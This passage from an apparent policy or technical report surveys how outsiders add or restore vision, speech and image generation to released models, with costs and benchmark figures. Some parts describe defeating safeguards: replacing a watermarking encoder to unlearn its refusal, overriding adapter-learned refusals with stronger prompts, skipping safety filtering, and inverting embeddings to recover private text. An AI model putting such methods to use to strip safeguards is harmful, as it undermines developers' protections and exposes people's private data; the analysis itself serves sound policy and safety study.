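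Zhao and colleagues also considered an attacker who swaps in an ordinary encoder and decoder. They argued that adapting the speech model to the new codes would take a lot of data and compute, but they did not try it. Their supporting plot compares clean and watermarked speech within their own system, not their system with an ordinary one. In any case, the attacker could keep the speech model and decoder and replace only the encoder, or search for the codes of one recording. Training a replacement could even start from the published encoder, which already handles clean speech correctly and needs only to unlearn the refusal. Defeating an encoder of this kind should therefore cost no more than replacing one that the developer never released.

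## LLaVA and its successors: adding vision and speech to text-only models

People who add vision or hearing to a text-only model usually use an adapter to connect it to a ready-made encoder. Unlike the outsiders who restored Chameleon and MegaTTS 3, they have no original component from the developer to recreate. The adapter method became popular with LLaVA in April 2023, when OpenAI had shown that GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures but offered most users only text.

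### How a vision adapter works

In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA by combining the downloadable image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP with Vicuna, an open chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. LLaVA-1.5, an improved version they described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), works the same way.

The software first resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and outputs a feature vector for each one, a list of 1,024 numbers that describes the patch. The language model can't use these lists directly. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each text token enters the first layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and the feature vectors have a different length and follow a different scheme. The projector, a small network, converts each feature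 vector v into a vector h of the right length:

h = W₂ · g(W₁v)

Here W₁ has 4,096 × 1,024 weights, W₂ has 4,096 × 4,096, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The two matrices together have about 21 million weights, or 0.3 percent of the model's total. The original LLaVA used a single matrix, which at this size would have about 4 million weights.

The software places the 576 converted vectors in the same sequence as the embedded question, and the backbone processes them all as if they were words. Unlike Chameleon's image tokens, these vectors don't come from a fixed codebook and the output head doesn't score them, so the finished model can describe images but can't generate them.

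Training has two stages. In the alignment stage, the restorer freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the projector on pictures with captions. The goal is to make the correct caption, with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, as probable as possible:

p(caption | image, question) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | image, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

With most weights frozen, aligning the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 pictures of 576 tokens each takes about

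4 × 13 billion × 321 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or nearly 70 times as much as Anole.

The second stage, instruction training, uses questions and answers about pictures. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen and updated the projector and every weight of the language model. When they skipped this stage, the model scored 21.5 instead of 85.1 on their own test of 90 questions.

### LLaVA's compute bill and its GPT-4 teacher

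Few suitable conversations about pictures existed in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it human-written captions and object positions from COCO, a public image collection, and asked it to write dialogue as if it were an assistant looking at the photo. This produced 158,000 training samples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning.

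Alignment on 595,000 captioned pictures took four hours on eight A100 chips, and instruction training took ten, a total of 112 GPU-hours. That would cost about $330 at the late-2026 H100 price, excluding the GPT-4 queries. If each sample cost only one cent to write, the text cost $1,580, nearly five times as much as the computing. Unlike Anole's restorers, the team also depended on OpenAI's permission to use GPT-4.

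LLaVA's score of 85.1 means that GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers 85.1% as highly as those of text-only GPT-4. The score doesn't measure how close LLaVA came to the version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, and the judge may have favoured a style that LLaVA learned from GPT-4. On a harder set of 60 questions, LLaVA scored 67.3, against 38.1 for BLIP-2 and 19.1 for OpenFlamingo, two earlier open systems. It still made elementary mistakes, such as reporting strawberry yogurt when asked about a fridge that contained strawberries and plain yogurt.

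LLaVA could also name Elon Musk from a photograph, although no picture of him appeared in either training stage. The team suggested that CLIP's encoder had already learned his face. Restorers therefore inherit abilities they never trained for, including some that a cautious developer might suppress, such as recognising faces.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 558,000 image-text pairs for alignment and 665,000 samples for instruction training, all publicly available. The two stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100s, or 208 GPU-hours, which would cost around $610. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 80.0 on VQAv2, a test of short answers about photographs. Alibaba's Qwen-VL, trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs and 50 million further samples, scored 78.8. Liu and colleagues could also discard up to three quarters of their training data at random without a significant loss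 in performance.

The more recent *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) supports these compute figures. It lists 44 A100-hours for fitting a projector to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, close to the 48 hours of the original alignment stage. It also reports compute for failed work, which is rare. Pilot runs and unsuccessful variants raised the project's total to 3,600 GPU-hours, 13 to 29 percent more than the 2,800–3,200 it would otherwise have used.

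### LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and the $16,000 budget

Later LLaVA models used far more data. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a model with Alibaba's Qwen3 as its backbone. The team started with the same 558,000 alignment pairs, then added a stage, training every weight on 85 million captioned images, before instruction training on 22 million samples. They put the training budget at $16,000.

That budget depends on low GPU prices. The extra stage alone took 3.7 days on 128 A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, or about 11,400 GPU-hours. To stay within $16,000, the team must have paid no more than $1.41 per GPU-hour. At the H100 price of $2.95, this stage would cost about $33,500. The budget covers training compute, so it presumably excludes captioning 85 million pictures with another model.

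The 8-billion-parameter version beat Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 tests. Most margins were small, and the newer backbone probably accounts for some of them. The model's largest loss, 25.2 to 32.8, was on a version of MMMU-Pro that prints the question inside the picture. It was slightly ahead, 37.4 to 36.3, on the ordinary version, which supplies the question as text. MMMU-Pro is a harder form of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures from 30 subjects.

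### Vision for gpt-oss-20b in about three weeks

OpenAI released its text-only gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. About three weeks later, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory published a version of the smaller model that accepts images. It is one of nine models that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *InternVL3.5*.

They connected their own 300-million-parameter image encoder to gpt-oss-20b and trained all the weights of the combined model. The encoder turns each section of a picture into 1,024 feature vectors, which a compression step reduces to 256 before they reach gpt-oss-20b. They trained the model on about 250 billion tokens of text and images, then on 130 billion tokens of higher-quality examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces its better answers.

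If gpt-oss-20b went through both datasets in full, then with about 4 billion active parameters it needed

6 × 4 billion × 380 billion ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the chip speed in the European Commission's example, this takes around 5,200 H100-hours, or $15,000. At a tenth of that speed, it would cost $150,000. Neither figure includes the reinforcement learning.

The work took only three weeks because Wang and colleagues already had the encoder, most of the data and a training recipe that they were applying to eight other models. The work specific to gpt-oss included writing faster code for its unusual attention layers. A team without the encoder, data and recipe would have needed much longer, and probably more money for failed runs.

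Wang and colleagues compared the result with models that their developers had built to accept images. Kimi-VL, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is similar in size. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and the version they tested dates from two days after the gpt-oss release.

| Model | MMMU | MathVista | MathVerse (vision only) | WeMath | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
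| gpt-oss-20b with added vision | 72.6 | 78.0 | 57.0 | 41.4 | 56.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 64.0 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72.6 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 71.1 | 74.1 |

The rebuilt model tied with GPT-5-nano on MMMU and beat Kimi-VL on average, but scored well below OpenAI's models on most of the mathematics tests. The language backbone, as well as poorer vision, may contribute to this gap. The same team's version of Qwen3-30B, with the same kind of encoder and training, averaged 59.0, so the choice of backbone alone can change the average by three points.

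### A small projector for a 743-billion-parameter model

Training all the weights of a very large backbone is impractical for small teams. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues kept the backbone frozen even during instruction training in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026). They reported adding vision to GLM-5.2, an open text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training a projector with 50 million parameters, about 0.007 percent as many as the model. The image encoder, with about 400 million parameters, came from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

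Kimi K2.6 also supplied a projector, but one fitted to its own language model. Lee and colleagues adapted it using the vocabulary that the two language models share. Each shared token t has one embedding in the old model and another in the new one, so they looked for the matrix W and offset c that make

Σₜ ‖W · eₜ(old) + c − eₜ(new)‖²

as small as possible, then applied the same conversion to the projector's output. The calculation takes minutes on one GPU. It gives only a rough starting point: in their measurements on Qwen3 models, the remaining error was 77 to 89 percent of the size of the embeddings themselves. Ordinary training did the rest.

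The training set had 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources, with text written by Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. The team then used reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems rendered as pictures, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checking the answers. This second stage was mainly meant to repair a side effect of the first, whose examples had taught the models to answer without reasoning. It raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMMU-Pro from 26.5 to 31.9. The 32-billion-parameter model's score stayed roughly the same, moving from 44.4 to 43.4, so someone restoring vision to a large model could probably skip this stage.

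The team's settings allow a cost estimate for that 32-billion-parameter model. Its first stage processed about 1.3 billion tokens, including padding, so it took

4 × 32.8 billion × 1.3 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This would cost around $290 at the European Commission's chip speed and $2,900 at a tenth of that speed. GLM-5.2 needs far more hardware, even with its weights frozen. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which requires at least 19 H100s to hold in memory. Three eight-GPU machines would be the practical minimum, and renting them costs about $1,700 a day. A small company can afford that, but its staff would also need to know how to run a model across several machines.

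With the adapter, GLM-5.2 scored 71.4 on MMMU and 56.8 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3 models with the same encoder and projector design scored 31.9 on MMMU-Pro at 4 billion parameters and 45.3 at 14 billion, so most of the improvement seems to come from the backbone. Lee and colleagues later applied the recipe to the next version, GLM-5.3, which scored 62.9. A developer that releases a stronger text-only model therefore also lets outsiders build a stronger vision model, with about the same work on the adapter. The effect has limits, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did no better than the 14-billion one, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, matched GLM-5.2.

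### The vision adapters Meta described but held back

Meta had already built the vision and speech adapters that its released Llama 3 models lacked. It described them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, but called the resulting models "not yet ready for release". It released vision versions of the two smaller models that September.

Meta's vision design adds cross-attention layers to the backbone, one after every fourth existing layer, so that the model can use the image as it processes text. LLaVA instead places image vectors among the words. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, Meta's added layers have about 100 billion parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as the projector Lee and colleagues trained.

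Meta trained the adapters on about 6 billion image-text pairs and then 500 million more at higher resolution, over 5,000 times as many samples as LLaVA-1.5 used. It updated the image encoder but kept the language model frozen to preserve its performance on text. Between the two main training stages, Meta replaced the frozen base model with the version it had trained as an assistant and kept training the same adapter. An adapter trained with one version of a language model can therefore be a useful starting point for training with another version.

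The largest version scored 64.5 on MMMU, compared with 69.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two were nearly equal at reading documents (92.6 versus 92.8 on DocVQA) and charts (85.8 versus 85.7 on ChartQA).

Outsiders got similar results with a small model without using Meta's adapters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's withheld model scored 49.6 on MMMU and 84.4 on DocVQA. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, scored 48.8 and 87.2 in the comparison published with its successor, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. It was a practical replacement for the withheld model, but it did not restore vision to Llama because it used a different backbone.

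### Speech for Llama 3

A speech adapter works like LLaVA's projector, but on segments of audio instead of patches of an image. Meta's 1-billion-parameter speech encoder produces a feature vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound. An adapter of about 100 million parameters merges these vectors in pairs and resizes them to match the language model's embeddings. Ten seconds of speech then takes up 125 positions in the sequence, about a fifth as many as an image does in LLaVA-1.5.

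Meta pretrained the encoder on 15 million hours of recordings. Meta then used 230,000 hours of transcribed speech, 90,000 hours of translations and 85,000 hours of synthetic dialogue data to connect the encoder to the frozen language model. The 70-billion-parameter version got 3.1 percent of words wrong on a difficult set of English audiobook recordings, compared with 4.9 percent for OpenAI's Whisper. Meta used a separate, proprietary speech generator for spoken replies.

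A startup called Fixie AI had Ultravox, a speech version of Llama 3, running before Meta published any of this. Willison (2024) tried it in a web browser and, in the blog entry *10th June 2024*, called it effectively an open version of half of GPT-4o, whose voice features OpenAI had demonstrated but not fully released. The missing half was speech output, which Ultravox handled with a separate program. Fixie AI's *Ultravox* code repository describes versions for Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, all built with a projector that converts audio into the language model's input space.

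Fixie AI found a way to do without a stronger teacher like GPT-4. For a version based on Llama 3.1 8B, it took recordings with transcripts and had Llama itself write a continuation of each transcript. It then trained the adapter so that, at every step of the continuation, Llama would give the same next-token probabilities after hearing the recording as after reading the transcript. In symbols, the training reduces the difference between

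p(next token | audio) and p(next token | transcript)

The released model's outputs thus serve as the correct answers for training the component that restores its speech input. Both Llama and the Whisper encoder stayed frozen, and training ran on eight H100s. The finished system took about 150 milliseconds to produce its first text token on an A100. According to a later *Model Card for Ultravox*, Fixie AI still froze the language model but had started fine-tuning the Whisper encoder as well.

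*LLaMA-Omni* restored speech output as well as input. Its developers added a speech encoder, an adapter and a speech decoder to Llama 3.1 8B, so the model can generate text and speech at the same time. They trained it on 200,000 spoken instructions with spoken responses. Training took less than three days on four GPUs, or at most 288 GPU-hours, which would cost no more than $850. Its response delay was as low as 226 milliseconds. This isn't directly comparable with Ultravox's figure, because Ultravox still has to turn its text into sound.

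Making a speech adapter bigger seems to help only up to a point. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) compares several sizes with a frozen encoder and reports that performance levelled off at around 122 million parameters, close to the size Meta chose.

### Where adapters fall short

Scores on picture questions can make an adapter look better than it is, because a strong language model can answer many of them without the picture. Lee and colleagues measured this by removing the images. GLM-5.2 scored 71.4 on MMMU with images and 63.6 without them, so the adapter added only 7.8 points. On MMMU-Pro, it added 14.5. The image-free MMMU score is within a point of what Llama 3's largest vision version scored with images two years earlier, on a slightly larger set of the same questions. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of gpt-oss-20b's 72.6 came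 from the vision added to it.

A fair comparison between adapters and models trained on images from the start would hold the architecture, data and compute constant. None of the comparisons with GPT-5-nano or GPT-4o does this, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained either one. The clearest evidence available concerns a narrower question: how much a restorer loses by freezing the backbone. Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both added vision to the same four Qwen3 models. Their MMMU scores were:

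| Qwen3 backbone | Frozen, only a projector trained | All weights trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.1 | 66.6 | 17.5 |
| 8B | 63.0 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| 14B | 62.6 | 73.3 | 10.7 |
| 32B | 64.2 | 76.9 | 12.7 |

In every comparison, the fully trained model scored at least ten points higher than the one with a frozen backbone. Wang and colleagues also used vastly more data, and a much larger encoder for the 32-billion-parameter model, so unfreezing the backbone doesn't account for the whole gap. Lee and colleagues limited the length of answers, which may have lowered their scores. Still, the gap is large enough that the fully trained gpt-oss-20b scored about as well on MMMU as the frozen GLM-5.2, which has 35 times as many parameters.

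A more basic weakness is comparing several pictures. On BLINK, a set of 14 visual tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 39.6 on the eight tasks with multiple images, compared with 37.8 without the images and 37.1 for random guessing. In 44.5 percent of cases, it never produced a usable answer. All its training examples contained a single image, and it did not learn to compare images from them. On tasks with one image, seeing the picture raised its score by 24.4 points for judging where objects are relative to each other, but by only 4.1 for locating an object. For comparing the brightness of surfaces, seeing the picture lowered its score by 14.1 points.

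Some of these gaps can be closed one at a time with little data. Lee and colleagues trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of a single task. Accuracy at matching the same point in two pictures rose from 26.2 to 56.4 percent, and at judging which pictures look alike from 57.8 to 84.4 percent. Scores on the other tasks stayed level or improved. Accuracy at counting rose less, from 40.0 to 45.8 percent. A restorer who needs one visual skill may therefore need little data, but matching a commercial model on every task takes much more.

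Safety is another weak point when the backbone stays frozen. Lee and colleagues note that any behavior learned through the adapter acts like an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger prompt can override. A restorer therefore could not rely on the projector to make the model refuse certain vision requests.

How well a model sees fine detail depends heavily on its vision encoder, and a restorer can improve this just by downloading a better one. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* compares encoders using the same language model and training data. With CLIP's encoder, the model averaged 52.3 on tests of reading text and documents. With the team's newer encoder, it averaged 56.2 at the same resolution and 61.1 with larger images.

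## CLIP: training image generators on a released encoder

LLaVA's image encoder came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. OpenAI released CLIP's weights in early 2021. It also described DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from captions, but did not release the generator. The people who restored Chameleon's image generation could switch on an ability that Meta had already trained. CLIP cannot generate pictures, so outsiders had to find a generator elsewhere and could use CLIP only to match pictures with words.

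### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

CLIP has two encoders. One turns a whole picture into a single list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length, so software can compare them directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N pairs and compared every picture with every caption. If uᵢ is the embedding of picture i and vⱼ that of caption j, both scaled to length one, their similarity is

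sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

where τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences count. Training then lowers

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures the probability the model assigns to the right caption for picture i out of all N, and the second measures the probability it assigns to the right picture for caption i. The objective is called contrastive because the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. With N set to 32,768, each batch contains more than a billion pairings, nearly all of them false.

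Radford and colleagues first trained the model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned too slowly. Training it to match images with captions instead was about four times as efficient as even a simplified form of word prediction. This easier task rewards an embedding for keeping whatever separates one caption from thousands of others, but not for keeping details that captions rarely mention. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to turn embeddings back into pictures.

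CLIP still took a lot of compute to train. ViT-L/14, the largest version with a transformer as its image encoder, took 12 days on 256 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. Restorers got the trained encoder for free and didn't have to repeat that training.

### Steering an existing generator

The cheapest route needed no training. Katherine Crowson combined CLIP with VQGAN, an image encoder and decoder that researchers outside OpenAI had published, and the method has been public since April 2021. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The software starts with random codes, which VQGAN's decoder turns into a picture. CLIP embeds the picture, and the software measures the distance between that embedding and the embedding of the user's prompt. It then adjusts the codes by gradient descent to reduce the distance, as in the search for Voxtral's voice codes,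 and repeats this process 400 times.

The Voxtral search has to match a particular recording, but this search can accept any picture that CLIP scores highly. CLIP's score for a single picture gives an erratic direction for the next change, so Crowson and colleagues averaged CLIP's scores over many cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each candidate. They also penalised large code values, which reduced stray patches of texture.

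Without training a generator, each picture takes more compute to make. One picture took 188 seconds on a V100, which would cost about 15 cents even at the late-2026 price of an H100. minDALL-E, a small open imitation of DALL-E, took 16 seconds per picture but had needed 792 V100-hours of training. On these figures, training a generator saves compute only after about 16,000 pictures.

OpenAI refused the team access to DALL-E and to GLIDE, its next image generator, so they compared their method with minDALL-E and with a reduced version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters gave VQGAN+CLIP an average of 4.6, against 3.3 for the better of two GLIDE variants and 2.7 for minDALL-E. The comparison favored the other models, because raters saw the best of five pictures from each of them and a single attempt from VQGAN+CLIP. But the team used only 12 prompts and told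 raters to put fit with the prompt above visual quality. Crowson and colleagues say they weren't aiming for photographic realism. The ratings show that the method was good at illustration, but not how close it came to the 12-billion-parameter DALL-E.

The method was also easy to devise. Ryan Murdock developed a very similar one at about the same time but did not release it. More than a dozen commercial apps adopted the public version, and people used it over 10 million times across a sample of these apps.

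### DALL-E mini

In July 2021, a team at a community event run by Hugging Face and Google Cloud trained a small image generator. According to the team's report, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the model had about 0.4 billion parameters and was 27 times smaller than DALL-E. The team trained it on 15 million captioned pictures, compared with 250 million for DALL-E.

Like Chameleon, DALL-E mini generates images by predicting image tokens from a caption, though it uses only 256 tokens per image. The team based the token-predicting network on BART, an openly released language model, and took the encoder and decoder from VQGAN. DALL-E mini uses CLIP only at the end, to pick the best 8 of 128 generated images. The team therefore relied less on CLIP than on OpenAI's published description of DALL-E and other laboratories' open models.

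Training took three days on one TPU v3-8, a unit of Google's AI chips, which would cost $173 at $2.40 an hour. Experiments and the search for good settings would have added about $1,000, though Google provided the chips for free. These trials would have cost nearly six times as much as the final run, whereas failed work added at most 29 percent in the project that refitted LLaVA-1.5's projector. This is probably because fitting a projector was routine by 2026, while few people outside OpenAI had trained anything like DALL-E in 2021.

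The team judged OpenAI's pictures to be of much higher quality but gave no score. DALL-E mini drew people and faces badly and most animals unrealistically. Training VQGAN for another twenty hours on two graphics cards hardly improved the faces. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. The model drew a convincing logo of an avocado-shaped armchair but nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer".

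Despite these faults, the model went viral in June 2022. Boris Dayma, one of its developers, had kept improving it, and it later took the name Craiyon. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* puts its output at around 50,000 pictures a day. By then the training set had grown to 30 million pictures, filtered to remove sexual and violent ones. OpenAI had no say in this filtering, and another developer rebuilding a withheld model could have skipped it.

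### The prior and decoder of DALL-E 2

OpenAI's next system gave outsiders a design that used CLIP directly. In April 2022, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described DALL-E 2 in enough detail to imitate, without releasing its weights. They froze CLIP and trained two networks to run it backwards. The prior turns a caption y into a plausible image embedding z, and the decoder turns z into a picture x. Together they give

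P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

This holds exactly because a picture has only one CLIP embedding, so choosing x also settles z.

Both networks are diffusion models. In training, the software adds noise to an example, and the network learns to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps. The prior, with 1 billion parameters, does this to embeddings. If z⁽ᵗ⁾ is an embedding with noise level t, training minimises the average of

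‖f(z⁽ᵗ⁾, t, y) − z‖²

where f is the network's guess at the clean embedding. When drawing, the system generates two embeddings and keeps the one closer to the caption's.

CLIP already places captions and pictures in the same space, so a restorer could try skipping the prior and feeding caption embeddings straight into the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on small models using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the measure of realism on which Chameleon scored 26.74 (lower is better). The decoder scored 16.55 without a prior and 7.99 with one. A caption's embedding is evidently close to those of matching pictures but not a good substitute for one. Training a decoder on caption embeddings from the start gave 9.16, so a restorer on a tight budget could skip the prior and lose fairly little.

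The 3.5-billion-parameter decoder generates images at 64 by 64 pixels. Two further networks, with 700 million and 300 million parameters, enlarge them to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. The team trained all of these parts on about 250 million pictures. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, DALL-E 2 scored an FID of 10.39, compared with about 28 for the first DALL-E.

### Karlo

Kakao Brain, a South Korean AI company, published a working model of this design on 1 December 2022, less than eight months after OpenAI's paper, as Choi reported in *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model*. OpenAI had built DALL-E 2 on a new, larger CLIP model, so Kakao Brain used the released ViT-L/14 instead. *Karlo v1 alpha*, the model's information page, lists a prior with 1 billion parameters, a decoder with 900 million and two enlarging networks with 700 million each. Kakao Brain trained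 them from scratch on 115 million image-text pairs. It saved some work by reusing CLIP's text encoder in the decoder, where OpenAI had trained a new one.

Karlo scored an FID of 14.43 on COCO. We can't calculate a meaningful recovery rate because CLIP can't generate images on its own and so has no starting FID. Karlo achieved about 77 percent of OpenAI's FID improvement from DALL-E to DALL-E 2, with less than half the training images and a decoder about a quarter of the size. This comparison is approximate, since the two teams may have prepared their test images differently. FID is also a poor measure of whether an image follows its prompt.

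Kakao Brain reports a million training steps for both the prior and the decoder but no batch size or GPU-hours, so the compute can't be calculated. The reduced GLIDE, which has 783 million parameters and a design close to that of DALL-E 2's decoder, is a rough guide. Its developers told Crowson and colleagues that it took 400 A100-days to train, which is 9,600 GPU-hours, or about $28,000 at the H100 price. Karlo has four networks of about that size or larger, so it may have cost several times more. That would be thousands of times the cost of Anole, because Karlo's networks had to learn what things look like.

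### What an embedding leaves out

A decoder can recover only the information that the encoder kept. If two pictures x and x′ have the same embedding, E(x) = E(x′), the decoder receives the same input for both, and training cannot enable it to distinguish them. It can only generate a picture consistent with the embedding they share.

CLIP's embeddings have room for a small part of a picture. In one version of DALL-E 2, Ramesh and colleagues stored each embedding as 319 numbers with 1,024 possible levels each, which makes

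319 × log₂ 1,024 = 3,190 bits

or about 400 bytes. An uncompressed picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 1.57 million bits, nearly 500 times as many. Yet this version scored an FID of 10.63, almost as good as the 10.39 of the main one. The decoder fills in the rest from its general knowledge of pictures, and a realistic invention satisfies FID as well as the truth would. To reproduce a particular picture exactly, the team needed a second set of numbers calculated from the original.

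Generating several images from one embedding shows which features CLIP recorded, because those stay the same while others vary. With a surrealist painting, the clock and the style stayed the same while less essential details changed. CLIP is worse at recording which property belongs to which object. DALL-E 2 had trouble generating a red cube on top of a blue cube, and its reconstructions of existing pictures also swapped colours and confused relative sizes. The contrastive objective probably explains this. A training batch seldom contains both "a red cube on a blue cube" and the reverse, so CLIP can match an image to its caption without learning the difference. DALL-E 2 also spelled badly, perhaps because CLIP doesn't record lettering precisely.

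An embedding can also contain information that the encoder's classifications don't reflect. When someone sticks a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as an iPod with 99.98 percent confidence. The decoder still generated apples from the same embedding, and never an iPod. A developer therefore can't tell from an encoder's classification errors what information it has discarded.

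Short texts fit into embeddings much more easily than pictures do. Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, the size DALL-E mini used, carry at most 500 bits, less than a sixth of the capacity calculated above. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) tested how much of a text an attacker can recover from its embedding. Its method, Vec2Text, guesses a text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference from the target embedding to correct the guess, repeating this for several rounds. In one example, it recovered the exact text after four corrections. It also recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Many database operators might have considered such embeddings safe to share.

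Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each encoder and many queries to that encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer queries and works on any text embedding without a separately trained model for each encoder. It aims to recover the key meaning rather than the exact words. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) builds on the original Vec2Text code to attack commercial embedding models.

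Recovering text is even easier when the encoder outputs a list of numbers for each position in the text instead of one list for the whole text. *JUICE* (2026) describes a decoder that correctly recovers 98.7 percent of tokens from the per-position lists produced by the text encoder of SigLIP2, a newer Google model similar to CLIP.

### Representation autoencoders

Image encoders also produce a separate feature vector for each patch of a picture. LLaVA uses these patch vectors, and a decoder can too. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, took three frozen encoders, kept all 256 patch vectors and trained a decoder to rebuild the picture. At 768 numbers per vector, that makes 196,608 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. With this many numbers, encoders built to recognise things need not throw away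 fine detail, though many researchers had assumed that they do.

The decoder learns from three measures of error: the difference between pixels, the difference as judged by a network trained on human perception, and how easily another network can tell the copy from a real picture. Zheng and colleagues then compared the originals with the copies using FID, where lower scores are better. Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which were designed to reconstruct pictures, scored 0.62. The new decoders, which required no cooperation from the encoders' developers, scored 0.53 with SigLIP2, 0.49 with Meta's DINOv2 and 0.16 with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of pictures.

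Zheng and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, but their settings allow an estimate. They trained for 16 passes through ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures, or 20.5 million pictures in all. A decoder of their default size has roughly 430 million parameters, which gives

6 × 430 million × 256 × 20.5 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This would cost about $23 at the chip speed in the European Commission's example and $230 at a tenth of that speed. The estimate leaves out the networks that evaluate the copies.

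Besides a decoder that can copy pictures, a generator needs another network, as in DALL-E 2, to produce the numbers that the decoder turns into a new picture. Producing 256 long vectors proved harder than producing the compressed codes of earlier systems. A standard diffusion model trained on these vectors scored an FID of 23.08 on ImageNet, compared with 7.13 when the team trained it on Stable Diffusion's codes.

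Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the width of the network. A diffusion model has to predict noise in all n numbers of a vector. If its internal state has only d numbers, with d smaller than n, its output can vary in only d directions and misses the noise in the others. For a model that memorises a single picture, they proved that the error cannot fall below

(n − d) / n

With d = 384 and n = 768, the minimum error is 0.5, and the measured error was 0.52. Making the network wider helped, but making it deeper did not.

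The network had also been training on examples that were too easy, because a given amount of noise hides less of a picture when more numbers describe it. Adding more noise lowered the FID from 23.08 to 4.81. Further changes and longer training lowered it to 1.51, or 1.13 with a technique that steers the model towards its better outputs. These scores are for generating images of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and aren't comparable with those on COCO. The best model took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or between $840 and $8,400, calculated as before. Finding these fixes took expertise and many experiments, but a later restorer can read about them.

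ImageNet has few pictures of text, and Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, found that decoders trained on it reproduce lettering badly. They kept SigLIP2 frozen and trained its decoder on different sets of pictures. The scores are again FIDs between originals and copies:

| Training pictures for the decoder | Number | ImageNet | Varied web photos | Rendered text |
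|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.462 | 0.970 | 2.640 |
| Web and AI-generated | 64 million | 0.437 | 0.683 | 2.406 |
| Web, AI-generated and text | 73 million | 0.435 | 0.702 | 1.621 |
| FLUX's own encoder and decoder, for comparison | – | 0.288 | 0.410 | 0.638 |

Training the decoder on fifty times as many general pictures barely improved the lettering, but adding 9 million pictures of text improved it a great deal. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from the decoder's training rather than the encoder. FLUX, a leading open image generator whose encoder was trained for copying, still did better. A different frozen encoder reached 1.372 on text, so the choice of encoder also matters.

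*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) recovers more detail with a decoder that uses the output of all the encoder's layers instead of only the last. This greatly improves the copies without changing the encoder or adding special pictures of text and faces. Some of the detail missing from the final output is therefore still present in earlier layers. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read those layers, but a customer who receives only finished embeddings from a paid service cannot, so publishing an encoder gives away more than selling access to it.

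### Attaching a generator to a language model

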